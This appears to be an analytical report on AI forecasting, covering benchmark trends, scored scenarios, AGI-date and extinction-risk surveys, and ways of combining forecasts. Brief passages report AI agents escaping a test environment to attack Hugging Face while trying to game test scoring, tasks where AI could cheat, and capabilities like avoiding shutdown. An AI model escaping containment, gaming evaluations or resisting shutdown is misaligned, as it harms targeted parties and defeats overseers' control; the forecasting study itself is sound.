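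The ECI and the time horizon have tended to rise together. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so a doubling every four months corresponds to 15 points a year. The agreement is reassuring, but it is weaker confirmation than it appears because both measures depend heavily on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and developers train their models on tasks of that kind.

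### What twenty indicators can add

If one benchmark can mislead, it seems safer to follow twenty. But correlated errors limit the benefit, as they do with forecasting questions. Let each indicator's forecast have an error with variance σ², and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two. The variance of the sum of n errors is nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ², and dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

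σ² × ((1 − r)/n + r).

Averaging 20 independent indicators (r = 0) makes the typical error (the square root of the variance) 78% smaller than with one. If r is 0.6, the variance falls only to 0.62σ², and the typical error is 21% smaller. With a thousand such indicators, it would be just under 23% smaller.

Two indicators with a correlation of 0.2 have a variance of 0.60σ², slightly lower than that of the twenty. A forecaster who already follows several coding benchmarks will therefore usually learn more from one measure of something else, such as how much customers pay for AI, than from a dozen more benchmarks. The 0.6 is only an illustration, because nobody has established the right value of r for AI. But Epoch AI notes that results on FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) and OSWorld (everyday computer use) are quite correlated with results on programming and security tests, perhaps because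 all of them reflect one underlying ability.

The formula also leaves out errors that all the indicators share. If every benchmark consists of neat, self-contained problems and most jobs don't, averaging the benchmarks will give a more precise estimate of how AI does on such problems, but it won't correct for the difference between those problems and most jobs.

### Trends against the LEAP panel

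LEAP's questions about the time horizon let us compare people's forecasts directly with extrapolations of the trend. The 80% horizon was 1.5 hours in April 2026. Doubling every seven months would bring it to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the same as the median expert's forecast, while doubling every four months would bring it to about 6.4 hours. Whether or not the experts did this calculation, their median forecast does not reflect the faster growth since 2024.

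METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview on 8 May. Naam's November essay puts the same model at 4 hours, which would already be above every group's median. Starting from the lower figure, even a doubling time of seven months gives 6.7 hours by the end of December. That is probably too high, because record-setting models tend to lie above the trend line. The faster trend looks like the better guide so far, but the question is still open.

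The panel's longer forecasts depart much further from any trend. Going from 1.5 to 8 hours takes 2.4 doublings, which would happen by September 2027 if each took seven months and by February 2027 if each took four. The median expert said 2030. Together with the forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, that date implies that the doubling time will soon lengthen from seven months to well over two years. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as limits on money or electricity. They may also have chosen a date that felt reasonable for a task that sounds hard, as AI researchers seem to have done in earlier surveys.

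Close familiarity with an indicator doesn't prevent underestimates either. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, came third among the 421 people in AI Digest's survey for 2025. She published her forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. A month later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her software engineering forecasts already seemed much too conservative.

Some forecasters in that survey would have done better on the Cybench security test if they hadn't ignored the past trend. But on SWE-bench Verified, people who reasoned from past benchmarks overestimated progress. They argued that scores usually rise quickly to the maximum once they start climbing, and predicted nearly 90%. The result was 81%.

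### How AI 2027 has scored so far

The AI Futures Project has published a more detailed test of forecasts that relied on indicators. Its scenario *AI 2027*, from April 2025, described how AI companies might automate their own research and included many numerical predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) calculates the pace of progress for each prediction, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65.

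The individual predictions varied a lot in accuracy. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion at the end of the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The company reached the predicted valuation of $500 billion in October instead of June.

The overall grade depends on how one averages these results. The project first combined the predictions within each category, such as revenue or computing power, and then combined the categories, which gave between 0.58 and 0.66. Averaging all 15 predictions directly gives a higher grade, with a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84, because seven of them concern computing power, which mostly grew as expected. If the scenario placed an event two years away, it would take nearly three and a half years at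 a pace of 0.58, and about two years and five months at a pace of 0.84. The project prefers the lower figures because it considers computing power less informative about AI's abilities than direct measures of them, which is a sensible reason but a judgement about AI that the data can't settle.

Another problem is that the grade for the time horizon depends on which trajectory counts as the forecast. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the project's 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the trajectory on the chart it originally published, which contained an error.

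The project also concluded that it had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025. As a result, its estimate for the end of that year was about the same as its original estimate for the beginning. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project (2026) accepts that this arguably makes the grade too harsh, since the speed-up did grow during the year.

The forecasters graded themselves, but they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet, and 0.65 isn't a flattering number. Some of the staff have also done well in the AI Digest survey. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. These are only the people who agreed to be named, so colleagues with worse scores may be missing.

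Another scenario from the same period has a similar record. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted that AGI was plausible by 2027, largely by extending trends in computing power and efficiency. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judges three of the essay's eight main predictions to be on track, one clearly wrong and four undecided. The wrong one was that freely available models would fall far behind. That depended on decisions by companies and governments, which are hard to predict from trends in computing power.

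### When one wrong indicator spoils the model

More elaborate forecasts multiply several trends together, so one bad estimate can ruin the result. In 2020, Cotra estimated when computers could train an AI as capable as a person by combining trends in spending, the price of computing power and the efficiency of training methods. According to Scott Alexander's later assessment, quoted in a reader's comment on another copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she was close on spending and prices but put the growth in efficiency at 30% a year, when it was about 200%.

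Over five years, growth of 30% a year multiplies efficiency by about 4, while growth of 200% a year multiplies it by 243. Cotra's figure came mainly from a study of AlexNet, a 2012 program that recognises images. By the time of the study, researchers had already found the easy improvements on that task, while harder tasks still had plenty of room for improvement. The trend was real, but it came from the wrong task. Cotra had said she was least sure of this number, which suggests that experts can sometimes tell where a model is weak even when they can't fix it.

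### Asking people how far a trend will bend

Forecasters can combine trends with opinions, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University proposed a way to do so. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, started with broad scenarios for 2025, such as one in which tension between the US and China rises while the AI industry booms. They broke each scenario down into trends that would precede it, and chose measurable quantities for each trend. Volunteers, mostly graduate students in relevant fields, saw the history of these quantities on a website called Foretell and were asked to forecast them.

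The researchers then compared the crowd's forecast with a statistical projection of past data. They divided the difference by the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval, so that a change in a steady series would count for more than the same change in an erratic one. For trade between the US and China in 2020, the projection was $635 billion, the interval was $151 billion wide and the crowd's forecast was $510 billion. The crowd expected a "trend departure" of (510 − 635)/151, or about −0.8. Trade was actually $560 billion, a departure of about −0.5.

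CSET's *Crowd performance analysis* reports the outcomes for the first 16 quantities. The crowd's average error on this scale was 0.28, and the projection's was 0.54. The crowd was clearly closer on nine quantities, the projection was clearly closer on two, and the other five were practically ties.

This is the most direct published test of whether tracking many indicators beats asking people, but it is small and took place in an exceptional year. The projection's worst error, 1.6, was on the share of software jobs that allowed remote work. The crowd knew that the pandemic would raise that share, and its error was only 0.1. On the eight quantities that concern AI, such as the number of research papers and military contracts, the crowd's lead was smaller, with an average error of 0.26 compared with the projection's 0.39. Some volunteers may have seen part of the data before they forecast it.

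The result still suggests that it is useful to start with the projection and have people adjust it when they know something that isn't in the past data. The adjustments don't always help, since even the median forecast in the 2022 tournament failed to beat trend extrapolation. They probably help most when something has clearly changed, as it had in 2020.

Combining several quantities into one index requires further judgement. Page and colleagues measured tension between the US and China by trade, visas, public opinion and Chinese military flights near Japan. The crowd expected departures of 0.9, 1.1, 0.5 and 0 respectively, which average about 0.6. Giving trade half the weight and the flights a tenth raises the result to about 0.8, while swapping those two weights lowers it to 0.4. The researchers decided against calculating a score for each scenario, because with so few quantities this would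 have increased the errors from choosing and weighting them without adding any insight.

### When the tests run out

An indicator can also fail because AI has become too capable for it to measure. METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which a system succeeds half the time, and estimating it requires tasks that the system often fails. By early 2026 few of these were left. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set of tasks as "nearly saturated", and METR now warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable. The 80% horizon, at which a system succeeds 80% of the time, is shorter, so it remains measurable for longer.

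The human times for long tasks are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. If those estimates were double the true times, the longest horizons would also be too long, by an amount that depends on the whole curve.

Adding harder tasks solves one problem, but it also means that the new figures aren't strictly comparable with the old ones. When METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks, it also removed 15 of the original tasks and changed 53, two fifths of them in total, usually because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or an AI could cheat. The revision raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, although neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks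 probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, because it had no strict rule for selecting them.

METR changed its tasks again in November 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one task, AI systems had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and the coding trend had not shown either weakness.

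### Indicators that disagreed in 2026

A forecaster who tracks many indicators also has to decide what to do when they conflict. The estimates below all describe how long a task AI could handle in 2026.

| Source of the estimate | Task length |
|---|---|
| Work inside Google, 80% success | about 9 minutes |
| Work inside OpenAI, 80% success, with Naam's adjustment | about 16 minutes |
| METR's tasks, Mythos Preview, 80% success | 3.1 hours |
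| Benjamin Todd's conversion of Anthropic's internal index | 30–40 hours |

Part of the disagreement comes from whose working speed is used to set the task times. An expert who knows a project may work up to ten times as fast as METR's contractors, and at ten times the speed a 3.1-hour task would take about 19 minutes, close to OpenAI's figure. But by the autumn the companies were using newer models, and when Naam converts those models' ECI scores into horizons, the horizons are 33 times as long as the tasks in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. He concludes that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is growing.

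He may be right about the gap but wrong about the growth. METR gives every model the same tasks, while a company's employees choose which tasks to give a model. As models improve, people tend to give them vaguer and harder work, so the success rate can stay flat. Todd's much higher estimate has a different weakness. The rule of five points per doubling comes from models whose horizons METR had measured, but he applies it far beyond them.

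Indicators also conflict on whether progress has sped up. Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, and METR sent four researchers to the company for 11 weeks to study it and other evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the researchers' estimate that scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that there was one jump, at Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Many people who follow the subject closely, including the METR team, had expected less acceleration.

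Forecasters who agree on every past score could still disagree about 2028, because how to extend the trend depends as much on the cause of the acceleration as on its size. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with research and rules out faster growth in the computing power used for training. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. If AI is responsible, progress could speed up further as the models improve, whereas progress driven by spending could slow down when investors cut back.

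### From scores to the economy

Forecasts of jobs or growth also depend on what people do with AI, and indicators of its abilities are a poor guide to that. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months* reports that maintainers of software projects rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's automatic tests, because the code was badly written or ignored the project's conventions. In 2025, while time horizons were rising quickly, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer to complete their tasks when allowed to use AI.

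Direct reports from users aren't necessarily better. Anthropic employees with access to the company's most capable internal model told METR that the model made them about 12 times as productive, yet the company's index was rising only about twice as fast as before. Both figures could be correct if employees write code much faster but still have to wait for computing power to run experiments. But the 12-fold figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and the programmers in METR's trial believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

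AI Digest's respondents also erred in both directions, overestimating public concern about AI and underestimating revenue. Epoch AI suggests that they did worse on such questions than on benchmarks partly because good data to extrapolate from was scarcer, and recommends collecting more. Revenue is probably the most useful of these measures for now, since customers don't usually keep paying for something just because it does well on tests. But revenue doesn't show whether those customers have become more productive.

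Better data won't remove the need for experts, because experts decide what goes into an index and which years to include. Sometimes outsiders can't check those decisions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Cotra agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence. Until such evidence appears, readers can't refit the trend with a different time window or weights, and have to decide how far to trust METR's researchers, much as they would with any other expert forecast.

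## AGI dates and extinction risk, where no forecast has been scored

Trust matters even more for forecasts of AGI and human extinction, because none has yet been scored against an outcome. Median dates for AGI range from 2028 to the end of the century, but the groups that gave them were often predicting different things.

LEAP's survey of April and May 2026 defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists.

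Metaculus has two questions with more concrete tests. "Weakly general AI" must pass a version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person through conversation, do well on a school mathematics exam and a language puzzle, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from limited practice. The "first general AI system" must pass a longer Turing test with hostile judges and assemble a model car. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews used a looser definition when it surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and that 22.3% said AGI already exists.

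| Forecasters | Date of forecast | What has to happen | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus crowd | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Cybernews respondents | October 2026 | AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person | 2029–2031 |
| Metaculus crowd | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts respondents | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
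| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | LEAP's definition of AGI | 2047, if before 2100 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | LEAP's definition of AGI | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts respondents | December 2024 | People could build machines to automate every occupation | 2098 |

The LEAP experts' dates for AGI assume that it arrives before 2100, which makes them earlier than unconditional dates would be. Under that assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. They also gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100. Multiplying by that figure lowers the chances to 20%, 40% and 60%, so AGI becomes more likely than not around 2057. These results are approximate because they combine the medians of two separate questions.

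AI Impacts' respondents gave a date about 15 years earlier than LEAP's experts did, and definitions can't easily explain the gap. Unlike LEAP, AI Impacts included physical tasks, which should have made its date later. LEAP's definition is stricter in some ways, since the AI has to beat unusually good professionals and be on sale, but these conditions seem unlikely to add so many years. The two surveys also had different respondents and different wording, and wording alone moved the answers of AI Impacts' respondents by 56 years.

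The heads of AI laboratories give dates close to the early end of the table. The Forecasting Research Institute quotes Dario Amodei's prediction from January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman said the same month that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. In August 2025, Demis Hassabis said AGI might take five to ten years. None of these statements includes a test for whether it was right.

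The effect of definitions is easiest to see when the same group answers several questions. In Hadshar's summary of the 2022 tournament's AGI forecasts, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI" was 2060. The term meant a system that could pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems and learn Montezuma's Revenge. In a survey soon after the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or that transforms the world as profoundly, and a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by then. More superforecasters answered the survey than the tournament question (78 compared with about 33), but the definitions probably explain most of the difference between the forecasts.

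LEAP's experts and superforecasters are only three years apart on a shared definition, and in 2022 the experts' date for "advanced AI" was 14 years earlier than the superforecasters'. For predicting when AGI will arrive, the definition usually matters more than which of the two groups is asked. The choice of forecasters can still matter. In January 2023 Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records, gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030. The tournament's superforecasters had given 1% a few months earlier. The questions differed and ChatGPT had come out in between, but these reasons seem insufficient to explain a thirtyfold gap.

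### Why Metaculus's date moved later

In August 2025 the Metaculus crowd expected weakly general AI in 2027. By July 2026 its median was August 2028, although measured capabilities had risen a lot. The crowd may have become more pessimistic about AI progress or decided that the question's terms were harder to satisfy than they looked.

Dates also drift later simply because time passes without the event. Suppose a forecaster thinks a question has a 29% chance of resolving in any given year. Her median is two years away, since 0.71² is about 0.5. If nothing happens for a year, her median will still be two years away. The crowd's date moved by about a year in 11 months, so the expected wait hardly changed.

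Because AI has been improving, a constant wait makes little sense if the obstacle is what AI can do, and more sense if the obstacle is that somebody has to run the tests. The question's version of the Turing test comes from the Loebner Prize, a contest no longer held, and AI companies gain little by teaching their best language model an old Atari game under the required conditions.

The longer history fits this explanation. Hadshar reports that at the end of October 2022 the crowd's dates were 2028 for the easier question, on weakly general AI, and 2040 for the harder one. Nearly four years later, the date for the harder question was eight years earlier, while the date for the easier one was again 2028. A crowd that had lost confidence in AI would have moved both dates later. The comparison can't rule out a loss of confidence during the final year, and the crowd's membership also changes,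 but a change of view about the resolution terms seems more likely.

### How likely is a catastrophe?

The 2022 tournament's AI experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and its superforecasters put it at 0.38%. The tournament also asked about a lesser catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. LEAP asked nearly the same question in May and June 2026. LEAP's figures in the table come from Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article.

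| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Experts, LEAP 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, LEAP 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

The experts' figure for 2100 was nearly six times the superforecasters' in 2022 and about twice theirs in 2026. The superforecasters' figure barely changed, so nearly all the narrowing came from the experts. AI experts in general probably didn't become much less worried over those four years. The tournament had recruited many people who work on catastrophic risks, while LEAP's panel includes economists and a broad range of computer scientists. Much of the 2022 gap was probably between people who study AI risk and everybody else, rather than between experts and superforecasters.

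Other samples show how strongly selection can affect the answer. In 2023 the median AI researcher in AI Impacts' survey gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. When organisers asked the audience at a public event at Harvard nearly the same question, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend, and partly to changes in the question and two more years of progress in AI.

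Current and former laboratory researchers have also given high figures. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50%, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade Research interviewed Irving for a series whose subjects the non-profit found through its own contacts, and it acknowledges that they aren't representative. Self-selection probably matters here, as it does for laboratory staff's forecasts of AI progress.

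A median also hides how much researchers disagree. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers in the 2023 survey ranged from 0% to 70%. By the end of 2024, the median had risen to 10%. Portfolio adds that about half the respondents gave at least 10%, and about a quarter at least 25%.

As with AGI, some disagreements disappear once the definitions are clear. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years, while LEAP's figure was 0.3% by 2030. A catastrophe in the 2026 study could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, but LEAP's definition required more than 800 million deaths.

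Expectations about the speed of progress explain some of the remaining disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median LEAP expert put the chance of a catastrophe, as LEAP defines it, by 2100 at 2% if AI progress by 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. That is a fivefold difference, but some informed people's estimates differ more than a hundredfold.

### Eight weeks of argument among 22 people

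In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, with 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, to find out why they disagreed. Both groups forecast the chance of an "existential catastrophe" from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that leaves humanity very few in number or very poor for at least a million years.

The organisers chose the two groups because they disagreed, so the gap between them is not an estimate of how far experts and superforecasters differ. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by members of the effective altruism movement. The concerned group began with a median forecast of 25%, and the sceptics began at 0.10%. The tournament's AI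 experts had given 3%, but that was for extinction alone, while this study also counted collapse.

The participants read background material, debated online and met on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, the sceptics' median forecast was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. The debate contributed little to even that small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because of the attention AI risk had started to get from policymakers and the public after GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the stalemate either.

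The two groups largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the concerned group gave 88%. They disagreed about what would happen next, including how long AI would take to get far beyond human ability, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, and whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very capable AI. The sceptics also expected society to respond better to the danger. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

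These disagreements came from different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of a severe outcome, and the sceptics gave 30%. These figures also include outcomes short of extinction, such as a halving of the population or very low well-being, so the longer period only partly explains the agreement. Many of the sceptics weren't complacent about AI. One thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance. If that is right, the gap between the groups' forecasts matters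 less for policy than its size suggests.

### Should one trust the better short-run forecasters?

If outcomes can't settle the argument, one could side with whoever has done better on questions that have resolved. This requires forecasting skill to last, and there is good evidence that it does. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu's *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, which covers two seasons of a geopolitical tournament, reports that accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate. But the skill must also carry over from short-run questions to the distant future of AI, and forecasters must have answered enough resolved questions for others to tell their skill from luck.

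In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks, but a modest correlation could easily have gone undetected. Suppose the true correlation between skill and belief in AI risk is 0.25, and luck accounts for 70% of the variation in people's scores. The measured correlation would be about 0.25 × √0.3, or 0.14. With 169 participants, a correlation would have to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant.

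Even a strong correlation could be misleading, because people who habitually give low probabilities score well when disasters don't happen, much as the "no change" rule did in the tournament. The same habit would lead them to give a low probability of extinction whether or not the risk was low. On the tournament's AI questions, the habit of giving high probabilities scored well instead. A useful test would need questions on which neither habit is enough to score well.

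Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) describe other ways to find skilled forecasters when questions take years to resolve, such as by their behaviour and psychological traits. However, researchers can check these signs only against forecasts that have resolved, so they would still have to assume that skill on short-run questions carries over to long-run ones.

### Scoring people on other people's answers

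A different approach is to score forecasters by how close they come to their peers' combined forecast, or by how well they predict it. The tournament used a version of this, reciprocal scoring, for its questions about 2100. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* explains that comparing forecasters with their peers keeps luck in how events turn out from affecting their scores. The scores are also available before the outcome is known.

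Whether the method identifies good forecasters depends on the peers' errors. Let t be the true probability, f one person's forecast and t + e her peers' combined forecast. Her squared distance from her peers is

(f − t − e)² = (f − t)² − 2e(f − t) + e².

The e² term is the same for everyone. If a forecaster's errors are unrelated to her peers', the middle term averages out to about zero over many questions, and the forecasters closest to their peers are also closest to the truth. If she makes the same mistakes as her peers, e and f − t have the same sign, and the middle term improves her score.

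The question about Olympiad gold shows how judging forecasts by their closeness to the superforecasters' can favor the less accurate one. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold. By that standard, a forecast of 3% would have looked almost perfect and a forecast of 30% much worse. When AI won gold, their Brier scores would have been 0.94 and 0.49, where lower is better.

For extinction risk, the result of peer scoring would depend on which camp's forecast served as the standard, and the camps dispute which forecast is right. Peer scoring could settle that dispute only if people could agree on a group whose errors were unrelated to either camp's. It may still encourage careful thought, which was one reason the tournament used it. Having each camp predict the other's answers would also show whether it understood them, but the 22 participants already understood each other well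 and still disagreed.

### Early questions on which the camps differ

Some questions will resolve well before 2100 and could give evidence about which camp is right, if the camps' forecasts clearly differ. One question in the 2022 tournament was whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of advanced AI, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The AI experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

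If Bostrom does so, the likelihood ratio will be 9 to 1 in favour of the experts. If he doesn't, it will be 0.91/0.99, or about 0.92 to 1, and a reader who first thought the groups equally credible would lower the experts' chance of having the better picture only from 50% to 48%. The question will therefore be informative only if the event happens, which both groups thought unlikely.

Even a "yes" would be less impressive than it sounds. The 9% is the median of only five AI experts, and the median for all of the tournament's experts who answered was 3%, which would reduce the ratio to 3 to 1. Figures from so few people are unreliable. Five AI experts in the tournament gave a median 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, but when 23 answered the same question in the later survey, their median was 5%. Bostrom might also use a lenient definition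 of AGI, as the researchers who say it already exists may be doing.

The study's 22 participants spent much of their time looking for better questions, which the organisers call cruxes. They judged each by how much people expected the answer to change their forecasts. For example, by the study's standards, an event would be a good crux for a sceptic who puts the risk at 1%, thinks the event 20% likely, and expects to raise her forecast to 3.4% if it happens and lower it to 0.4% if it doesn't.

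One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Participants' own estimates implied that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. This small change is not very surprising, because if both sides expected a single question to bring them together, they would probably disagree less already.

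The camps also wanted different evidence. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about whether researchers could get AI systems to pursue their developers' intended goals, while the sceptics' best cruxes were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Most questions about capabilities and near-term economic effects were weak cruxes for both groups, so the benchmark and revenue forecasts that are easiest to score will do little to settle this argument.

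Real events may provide a better test. The sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face after escaping from a test environment. LEAP had collected its catastrophe forecasts a few weeks earlier, so asking the same superforecasters again would show whether the attack changed their minds. They might reasonably answer that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored and get around it, rather than seeking power. To prevent such arguments, each camp would have to state in advance which events would change its forecast, and by how much. Even then, being right about AI in 2030 would not guarantee that a camp was right about whether people would survive it.

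## Combining the sources, and the arrival of AI forecasters

Someone who has an expert survey, a market price and a trend line for the same AI question can average them. The average will usually be more accurate than a source picked at random. The gain depends on how much the sources disagree and whether they err in the same direction.

### Why an average beats its typical member

The gain from averaging noted earlier, which equals the variance of the forecasts, follows from simple algebra. Call the outcome y, each forecast f and the average of the forecasts m. A forecast's error, f − y, is its distance from the average, f − m, plus the average's own error, m − y. Squaring that sum and averaging over all the forecasts gives three terms, one of which vanishes because the distances from the average add up to zero. Rearranging the rest gives

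(m − y)² = mean of (f − y)² − mean of (f − m)².

The squared error of the average therefore equals the mean squared error of the forecasts minus their spread.

Suppose experts forecast a benchmark score of 70, a market implies 50, a trend line gives 90, and the actual score is 80. The squared errors are 100, 900 and 100, with a mean of about 367. The average forecast is 70, so its squared error is 100. This equals the mean squared error minus the forecasts' mean squared distance from their average, which is (0 + 400 + 400)/3, or about 267. The average forecast's squared error is well below the mean for the three sources, but it only matches those of the experts and the trend line. Someone who knew to ignore the market could have averaged the other two forecasts and gotten exactly 80.

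An average of forecasts can be more accurate than every individual forecast if some are too high and others too low. If the outcome is 80, forecasts of 65, 75 and 100 average to exactly the right answer. Forecasts of 40, 50 and 60 are all too low, so averaging them hardly helps. The squared error of their average is 900, compared with a mean squared error of 967 for the individual forecasts.

In AI Digest's survey for 2025, some forecasts for FrontierMath were too high and others too low, so the errors cancelled out. The errors on AI companies' revenue did not cancel out because, as the AI Futures Project notes, the group as a whole underestimated it.

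### Four ways to combine forecasts

A few careless answers can distort a plain average but have little effect on the median, which improved accuracy by about one standard deviation in the 2022 tournament. However, the median also ignores a well-informed minority, such as a fifth of forecasters who have seen unpublished results. Neither method gives experts extra weight, and 20 experts in a group of 400 supply only 5% of the forecasts. To give them more influence, one can combine the experts' and the crowd's forecasts separately and then average the two results.

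Another method is to weight forecasters by their past accuracy. In the earlier example of two sources with independent errors and error variances of 1 and 2, the plain average had a variance of 0.75. The best weights, two thirds for the better source and one third for the other, reduce the variance to 0.67. If a misleading track record causes someone to swap the weights, the variance rises to 1. The possible loss from weighting is about three times the possible gain, so weighting makes sense only if the records are long enough to trust. In the experiment by Dana and colleagues, a rule that included such weights worked well, but it drew on far more resolved questions than AI forecasters have. The method will favour AI experts only if the records are about AI, because records from geopolitical tournaments would favour superforecasters.

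Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick proposed a simpler version in 2014 that ranks people by recent accuracy and averages only the best few, such as the top five. In simulations and 90 existing datasets, these "select crowds" did well under a wide range of conditions, while the whole crowd and the single best person each did badly under some.

Whether five experts should replace a crowd of 500 depends on how correlated the errors are within each group. Suppose the error variance is 4 for a member of the crowd and 2 for an expert. If errors within each group have a correlation of 0.3, the average of five experts has a variance of 0.88, while the crowd's can't fall below 1.2 however many people join. If the correlation is 0.1, the crowd's average has the lower variance, at 0.41 compared with 0.56 for the experts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical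 range for people, so either choice could be right.

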